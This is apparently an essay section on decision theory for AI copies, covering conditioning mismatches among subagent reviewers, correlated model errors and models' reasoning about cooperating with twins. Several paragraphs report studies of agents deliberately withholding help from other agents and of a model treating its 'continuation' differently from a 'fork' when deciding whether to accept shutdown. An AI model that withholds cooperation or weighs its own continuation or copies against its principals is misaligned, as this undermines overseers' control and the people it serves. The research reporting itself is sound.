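In 2015, Vincent Conitzer replied to the defence of EDT with a variant in which an evidentialist is certain to lose, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. His example works only if her choice is evidence about what she would do at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical. Copies of an AI model often face this kind of situation, because they run the same program on slightly different inputs.

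### Two identical reviewers

Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow common instructions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also covers teams whose members can't communicate freely. Many AI systems now fit this description. A lead model divides a task among subagents, which are often copies of one model.

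Suppose a draft goes through up to two reviews by copies of the same model. The reviews correspond to the driver's two exits. Each copy sees only the draft and can release it or pass it on. Releasing it at the first review is worth 0 because serious errors remain, and releasing it at the second is worth 4. If both copies pass it on, it goes to a busy person, and the result is worth 1.

The lead has instructed the copies always to pass drafts on, which earns 1, and then asks them what releasing a draft would be worth. Half of all calls are first reviews, so a copy can correctly answer that releasing this draft would be worth 2 on average. If the lead therefore changes the common instruction to "release", every draft goes out after the first review and earns 0.

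This is a conditioning mismatch, but the copies have the same interests and no common cause distorts their estimates. Each copy estimated the value of changing one call while the others stayed as they were, and the lead used that estimate to change them all. To avoid the mistake, the lead needs to compare complete runs under each instruction. If it averaged over calls instead of runs, it would choose 0.53, as in the table for the driver.

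Telling each copy which review it is doing works better. The copy can then pass the draft on at the first review and release it at the second, which earns 4. Giving the copies different names helps even if the names don't reveal the stage. Suppose the system assigns copies A and B to the two reviews at random, A always releases and B always passes drafts on. Half the drafts go out at the second review, so the average is 2, compared with 4/3 for the best policy that treats the copies alike. Itzhak Gilboa's version of the driver's problem has this solution. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a real driver has no way to become two people with different names, but software can run as two copies with different names.

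A lead that can't pass on all its information may still be able to pass on a decision. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can't explain the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it when to fire.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A lead might also ask several models the same question and trust the answer if they agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to figures cited in the paper.

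If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of one forecaster. That fraction is 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2 and 85% for three models with a correlation of 0.77. Adding more models like these would never bring it below 77%.

The comparison with people may exaggerate the problem. Two forecasters who both gave the true probability of a surprising event would make the same error when it happened, so some of the correlation comes from the events. The human figure also comes from separate research, which may have used different questions.

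*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models agree when both are wrong, so that two good models don't look correlated just because they both get the right answer. It finds more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Accurate models also share more of their errors, so newer models aren't necessarily more independent.

A lead can ask exactly the question it needs answered and still get the same wrong answer three times, so none of this is a conditioning mismatch. The lead's own mistake, if it makes one, is to treat the three answers as independent evidence.

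Similarity is sometimes useful. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things like a letter or a city. Some earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different one. Each model was paired with an independent copy of itself.

| Reward | Copies of a model that gave the same answer | People who gave the same answer |
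| --- | --- | --- |
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 4% |

Two copies that each chose evenly among four answers would agree 25% of the time, and with 25 answers they would agree 4% of the time. The models had more valid answers available than they used. They often wrote, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure answer as their copies. They did better when instructed to write a long list and choose from it at random. Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results.

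These models seem to have failed mostly at carrying out the strategy, since they had identified the right problem. Like the driver, the copies needed to randomise, but they did it badly. Randomising badly can also do harm outside a game. Ballestero and colleagues give a theoretical example of two firms whose AI agents screen job applicants by CV or by letter. 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive if the agents use different sources, compared with 69% if both use the same source, because the firms then make the same mistakes about the same people.

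### Other failures in teams of models

Teams of models can also fail because their members withhold help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents could help each other at no loss to themselves, and examined 8,807 private thoughts that the agents wrote during 45 runs. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task involved no market, and some weak results came from agents deliberately withholding what others needed. GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote about withholding and still did badly because it was less competent. What an agent writes may also be a rationalisation of a choice it made for other reasons. Neither deliberate withholding nor lack of competence is a conditioning mismatch.

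*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes groups of ten agents that tried to coordinate their guesses. Qwen3 often noticed that the group was swinging back and forth, but kept reconsidering its guess and got stuck. The evidence points to loops in Qwen3's own reasoning rather than a conditioning mismatch, and the loops persisted even when the researchers made its output more random. A conditioning mismatch could cause similar swings if every agent corrected the whole group's error at once, much as two buyers might each order everything their shop needed.

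Lost context is a separate fault, but it can make a mismatch possible. The reviewers had trouble only because nobody had told them which review they were doing. None of these studies removed that kind of information from an otherwise working team to see how its decisions changed.

### How language models reason about copies

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test whether a model can work out what CDT or EDT recommends, and others ask which answer the model favours. Models that were better at the first kind of question, or generally more capable, were more likely to take one box. Anthropic later found a similar trend towards EDT in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

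The attitude scores should be interpreted with some care. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her agent will learn to behave more like a causalist. Opus 4.7 said "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but an evidentialist could easily say the same.

In an informal check in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If they took one box because they followed EDT, they would have the combination that accepts bet A. But the models that answered a question about the smoking gene chose to smoke, as CDT recommends. Functional decision theory (FDT) fits all three answers. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the decision procedure it shares with its copies,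 so it would evaluate accepting bet A as a policy and refuse the bet. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 samples.

A model's statements about a theory may not predict its choices. When the prize in the opaque box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes and the other models didn't. DeepSeek and Grok had calculated expected values of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but drew opposite conclusions.

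Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices more directly by giving nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

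Some models read the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, so they had to assume what it would do otherwise. With the payoffs that Kimi K2.6 faced in the experiment described earlier, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50% if the opponent would otherwise defect, and above 75% if it would otherwise do the opposite of what the model does. Most models that reasoned this way made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

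This reasoning is sound for an evidentialist only if the score measures how closely the two choices are linked. Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such a score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. When models rated their similarity to one another, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. The models estimated the correlation badly in these cases, so the results don't isolate a case in which a model accurately estimates the wrong quantity.

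*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes agents that use their own plans to predict what similar agents will do, which can justify cooperation between twins. Copies of a program tend to respond to the same input in the same way, so this inference can be correct, unlike the self-delusion described earlier.

A model may also favour its copies for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had three models divide credits between themselves and another instance. An instance would shut down if its balance fell below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would gain 10,000 credits. It almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompts were identical apart from that word. A difference in predictability can't explain this.

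In another version, the prompt said that the researchers would repeat the test many times and measure success by the average credits a model earned. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its own copies more than credits for other models, which Perrault and Wilder interpret as a way of coordinating with instances that behave alike. The other two models may have made the reverse of the driver's mistake by optimising a single choice when the measure depended on a policy. Or they may have read the prompt as a request to earn as much as possible in the current round. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

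Of these studies, the Kimi experiment comes closest to isolating a conditioning mismatch, because its training graded answers one at a time and used those grades to change the model that produced all of them. After 70 training steps, Kimi's answers described cooperating with a copy as irrational in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. But the researchers built the mismatch into the training themselves.

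No study here isolates the mismatch in a working team. A test could give a lead model accurate estimates of what a single call would achieve, then check whether it uses them to rewrite an instruction that every copy follows. For comparison, a second lead model would get estimates for complete runs.
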